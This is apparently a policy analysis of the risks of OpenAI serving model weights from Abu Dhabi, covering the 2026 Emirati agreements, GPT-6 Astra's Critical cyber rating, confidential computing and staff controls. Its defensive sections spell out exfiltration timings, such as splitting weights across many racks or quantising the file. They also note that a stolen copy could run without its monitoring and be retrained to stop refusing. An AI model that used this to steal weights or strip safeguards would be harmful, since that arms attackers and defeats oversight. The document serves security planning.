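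OpenAI, Microsoft, G42 and the US government have made no binding public commitment about which weights the companies may place in Abu Dhabi. A private one may exist, since G42's licence conditions and the partners' contracts are secret.

OpenAI's practice is more informative than its statements. At the end of August 2026, GPT-5.2 was the only model available on chips in the UAE, according to OpenAI's frequently updated help page, *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* noted that the newer GPT-5.6 family was excluded. By the end of October, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.5 and one GPT-5.6 model, Luna. By late November, it offered the whole GPT-5.6 family there, but no GPT-6 model.

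In three months, the UAE went from running a model several versions old to running the generation just before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September. Astra's absence is weak evidence of a security policy, because OpenAI had also been slow to bring GPT-5.6 to the UAE, and a shortage of local chips could explain both delays.

OpenAI does not name the company that runs these chips. Microsoft is a likely candidate, because its Azure data centres were storing data for OpenAI's Emirati customers in November 2025 (Middle East AI News, *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers*). Another is Oracle, which announced a cluster of more than 4,000 Blackwell chips in Abu Dhabi that month (Oracle, 2025).

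OpenAI says it may check users' identities, route their requests and analyse usage outside the UAE. This lets it keep controlling accounts from America, but it requires a permanent connection between the Emirati machines and OpenAI's other systems. An intruder in either could try to use that connection to reach the other.

### The November 2026 agreements

On 2 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI entered into four agreements with Emirati bodies. The first is between OpenAI, the state oil company ADNOC, and G42, which acted through its subsidiary Inception42. The second covers a project to make government rules readable by AI systems, so that the systems can help officials issue permits. Under the third, Mubadala, the sovereign wealth fund, will use AI to analyse investments. The fourth is a five-year agreement between OpenAI and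 Inception42 to spread OpenAI's products through government, business and education.

Two of these agreements call for local weights. The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026) reports that ADNOC's system will run on OpenAI's GPT models with inference in the UAE, and its *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports the same for the government project. A pilot on food imports is already running. The official statement specified graphics processors in Emirati data centres, according to Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026).

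Several accounts say that ADNOC will be the first energy company to deploy OpenAI's "Frontier" technology. Frontier is a platform for coordinating AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), not a frontier model. ADNOC can use it with an older GPT model, and none of the partners has said which model it will get.

It is also unclear whose machines the ADNOC partnership will use. ADNOC referred to "in-country inference infrastructure", according to The Tribune's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42*. Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026) describes that infrastructure as G42's. If that is right, OpenAI would be putting weights on computers owned by G42, its landlord's parent company, and G42's administrators might be able to access the weights. But the magazine may have repeated a loose phrase from a press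 release.

ADNOC has given ChatGPT to more than 40,000 employees, and it wants OpenAI's models to work through decades of data from thousands of oil wells. Few state oil companies would willingly send such data abroad. Similarly, banks' compliance teams ask where a supplier processes their data as well as where it stores them, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The Gulf's AI maturity test, according to OpenAI*.

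An older model can satisfy rules on data location, but customers paying to get oilfield plans in hours instead of months will want the best one. OpenAI was also seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state investors, including MGX, when it signed the deal, but no evidence links the investment to a promise about models.

### What GPT-6 Astra's rating changes

OpenAI classifies its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, given suitable tools, Astra can find new security holes and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended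 targets, without needing human instructions at every stage. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model rated Critical during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger encryption of the weights and more monitoring. It paused any Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The restrictions also include encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches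 Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

These requirements cover how OpenAI protects the model, and OpenAI hasn't publicly tied them to a country. A hall in Abu Dhabi could in principle meet them. But the rating means a mistake there would do more harm. Some of the safeguards against misuse are in separate software that monitors users' requests and blocks harmful ones. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without that software and retrain it to stop refusing. He would then have a tool for breaking into other systems, perhaps including those that protect OpenAI's next model.

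The ADNOC agreement includes help with cyber security through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Blue. If ADNOC wants to use Astra for that work and have it processed in the UAE, OpenAI would have to run its most heavily protected model there. It is unclear which model the programme will use in Abu Dhabi or where it will run.

### Four ways to serve Abu Dhabi

OpenAI can keep all its model weights in the United States, keep smaller or older models in Abu Dhabi, keep its strongest model in a sealed area there, or train new models on the site. The table lists what four kinds of attacker could reach in each case.

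| Choice | Host's staff | Host state | A third state's spies | Remote intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve from the US | No weights | No weights, but it could block the service | Nothing new; they would have to attack an American site | Nothing new |
| Serve smaller or older models locally | Machines that hold older weights | The same machines, with police powers and plenty of time | Older weights, through staff or suppliers | Older weights, and perhaps a path into OpenAI's other systems |
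| Serve the strongest model in a sealed area | Power and cooling; the machines only in an emergency | The machines, by force or with an insider's help | The strongest weights, if they recruited an insider | The strongest weights, if they broke OpenAI's software or stole its keys |
| Train there | As in the sealed area, with more deliveries and repairs | The same, plus unfinished models | Also training software and methods | Also the accounts of researchers working from abroad |

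Until recently, OpenAI normally served its models from the United States. In late 2025 it let customers store data in ten regions but guaranteed local inference only in the United States, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*. Rules on data location and the risk that someone cuts the undersea cables are better reasons to run models closer to users than the usual one, which is to reduce delay. A delay of a tenth of a second or so matters little when a reply takes several seconds to write.

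OpenAI now serves smaller or older models in the UAE. Theft of a model does less damage as the model ages, because competitors publish models that match it. The withdrawn Biden control followed this logic by exempting closed models trained with no more computation than the best open ones. OpenAI could voluntarily adopt the same test and place abroad only models that a thief could match with a free download. The GPT-5.6 family probably doesn't pass yet, since it was OpenAI's newest as recently as August.

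An Emirati version of ChatGPT would raise the same question. OpenAI was working with G42 on one that would speak the local dialect and might restrict some content, according to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. OpenAI planned to fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. A fine-tuned model keeps nearly all the abilities of the original, so a copy of it would be almost as valuable to a thief. G42 can help without having a copy, by supplying example conversations and leaving the training to OpenAI.

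In a sealed area, only OpenAI or Oracle employees could open the doors, and Khazna's technicians would maintain power and cooling from outside. Broken drives and circuit boards would be destroyed on site instead of being sent out for repair. This would keep Khazna's ordinary staff away from the machines, but it would be a much weaker barrier to the host state, which controls the police, the airport and the American employees' visas.

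Training in Abu Dhabi would expose the weights most. A training run repeatedly saves checkpoints to storage, and researchers need constant access to inspect results and fix problems. Finished weights must also leave the site before other data centres can use them, so the operators could not treat every large outgoing file as suspicious. The site would have enough hardware. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Texas site, a number OpenAI has not confirmed, and the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi will hold about as many. Training there would still conflict with OpenAI's stated aim of keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America, and it seems the least likely of the four choices.

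### Encryption and confidential computing

Patel and colleagues sort the defences into cyber, hardware, physical and human layers. Each layer has gaps, which other layers can cover. OpenAI and Oracle can manage most of the cyber and hardware layers at Stargate UAE themselves, but the physical and human layers depend partly on Khazna, which employs the building staff.

Their cyber layer starts with keeping each customer's work separate, as good American cloud companies do. They also want the UAE to pay for American-led teams to attack the site and find unknown flaws before an enemy does. In the hardware layer, they recommend keeping weights on drives that customers' software cannot access, and checking components for tampering before the racks go into service.

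Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but not in use, because the chip has to decrypt them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them in use. The chip isolates part of its memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. When the machine starts, the chip signs a summary of the software it has loaded, using a secret key built in by the manufacturer. OpenAI could check this summary from a server in America and send the key that decrypts the weights only if the summary matches the one it expects, so an administrator who had altered the software would not receive the key.

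This works well against a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator, but it is vulnerable to someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD server processors that needed physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. Both companies treat physical attacks of this type as outside the scope of their protections. AI chips are harder to attack in one respect, because their memory sits in the same package as the processor and is difficult to tap. But they depend on the server around them, and a state-funded laboratory could study a stolen machine for years.

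Holding the keys in America would also limit what a government could gain by seizing the building. Chips lose the contents of their memory soon after the power goes off, so soldiers who unplugged the racks would be left with encrypted drives and blank chips. A secret operation would be more dangerous, because the machines would stay on and nobody in America would know to withhold the keys. However, after a power cut the site could not restart its models until its link to America was working, and a war with Iran might cut off both the power and the link at once.

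OpenAI is not publicly committed to using confidential computing in the UAE, and its promises about Astra's weights mention only protection and encryption.

### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who steals model weights over the network has to send the file out, so Patel and colleagues want operators to slow and monitor outgoing traffic. This is relatively easy at an inference site, because the weights need to come in only once and never need to leave, and the outgoing traffic is mostly replies to users.

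Limiting outgoing traffic is less effective at a large site because it sends a lot of replies. With all outgoing traffic limited to 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy out two terabytes of weights. But 100,000 chips, each producing 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes a token, send out 400 megabytes of text every second. A limit on the whole site has to be at least that high, and at that speed a thief could copy out the same weights in 83 minutes. In practice, the thief would use a small share of the traffic to avoid notice, which would take longer.

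| Route for two terabytes | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Site-wide limit of 1 megabyte a second | 1 MB/s | 23 days |
| The full text output of 100,000 chips | 400 MB/s | 83 minutes |
| One percent of that output | 4 MB/s | About 6 days |
| The text output of one rack of 72 chips | 0.29 MB/s | 80 days |
| The text output of 100 racks, each sending a different part | 29 MB/s | 19 hours |

A site-wide limit is therefore weak, and most of the protection has to come from limits on each rack. A single rack has little legitimate text to send, so an intruder who controls only one would need months to copy the model. But every rack holds the whole model, so an intruder who had broken into a hundred racks could take a hundredth of the file from each, as the last row shows. To guard against this, the operators would have to look for the same small excess in many racks at once, and administer the racks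 separately so that one stolen password does not give access to them all.

These figures make the defense look stronger than it is, because a thief can halve the size of the file by reducing the precision of the weights, with some loss in the model's quality. Some customers also need images, and a one-megabyte image is as large as 250,000 tokens of text, so racks that generate images need much higher limits. OpenAI's list of exclusions from UAE inference included image generation in August and October, but no longer did by late November. Running image generation on separate racks with a smaller model would keep the limits tight on the racks that hold the valuable weights.

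No network limit affects a person who walks out with a drive.

### Inspections and staff

Inspectors concerned about weights would check more than the number of racks. They would look for equipment that doesn't belong in the hall, broken seals on server cases, and parts whose serial numbers differ from the delivery records. They would also compare the list of people who entered the hall with the list of approved repairs. Unannounced visits matter even more for these checks than for counting racks, because someone can remove an extra device in a minute, much faster than they could replace a missing rack.

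G42 says it screens employees and visitors under its Regulated Technology Environment. Screening people and needing fewer of them on site both reduce the number a spy can approach. At a sealed hall, OpenAI could require two people for every repair, ban phones and storage devices, and bar anyone from both approving and carrying out a repair. A bribed technician would then need an accomplice. These rules would slow repairs, and a site with 100,000 chips has failures every day, so the operators would be under constant pressure to relax them.

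### How much security would be enough

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level is meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the one before. The Abu Dhabi examples are illustrations and do not come from RAND.

| Level | Attackers the developer should withstand | Example in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
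| 1 | Amateurs | Someone trying stolen passwords |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A hacker who exploits a known flaw in a neglected server |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A bribed technician |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state intelligence services | Chinese spies for whom the site is one target among many |
| 5 | The same services' highest-priority operations | Spies with years to spend, or with help from inside the Emirati state |

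An older model that competitors have nearly matched might need only level 3, because few states would spend much to steal it. Astra can attack well-protected systems on its own, which makes it an obvious priority for intelligence services and suggests it needs at least level 4, or level 5 if OpenAI takes the rating seriously. Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. In Abu Dhabi, those agencies would be working on foreign territory as guests of the host government.

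The same report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Serving a model from many countries makes this harder, even if every site is well run.

The published information about Stargate UAE is not enough to place it on the scale. G42 has described its controls in general terms, without an outside assessment, and OpenAI has said little about its own measures inside the data halls.

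### Theft from American sites

Supporters of hosting abroad can reply that thieves could also steal weights in the United States. Intruders can reach an American server from anywhere, spies can bribe an engineer in California, and Patel and colleagues argue that the same defences would protect models in both countries. The reply is largely right about remote intruders, because the quality of OpenAI's software and its care with passwords matter more against them than the data centre's location.

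To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that OpenAI serves a model from 20 American sites, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of losing the weights in a year. The chance that at least one loses them is about 2 percent. Adding an equally secure site in Abu Dhabi would raise it to 2.1 percent, but adding one with a 2 percent chance of losing them would raise it to 3.9 percent. The average security of OpenAI's sites is therefore a poor guide to the risk, because a thief needs only one copy and can choose which site to steal it from.

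The reply is weakest on physical access and the power of the host state. In Texas, the US government, which wants to keep the weights from China, can itself search a suspect's home, arrest him and prosecute him. In Abu Dhabi, American investigators would need the cooperation of a government whose national security adviser chairs G42. They would probably get it against a Chinese spy, but might not against an employee who had copied the weights for someone in the Emirati state.
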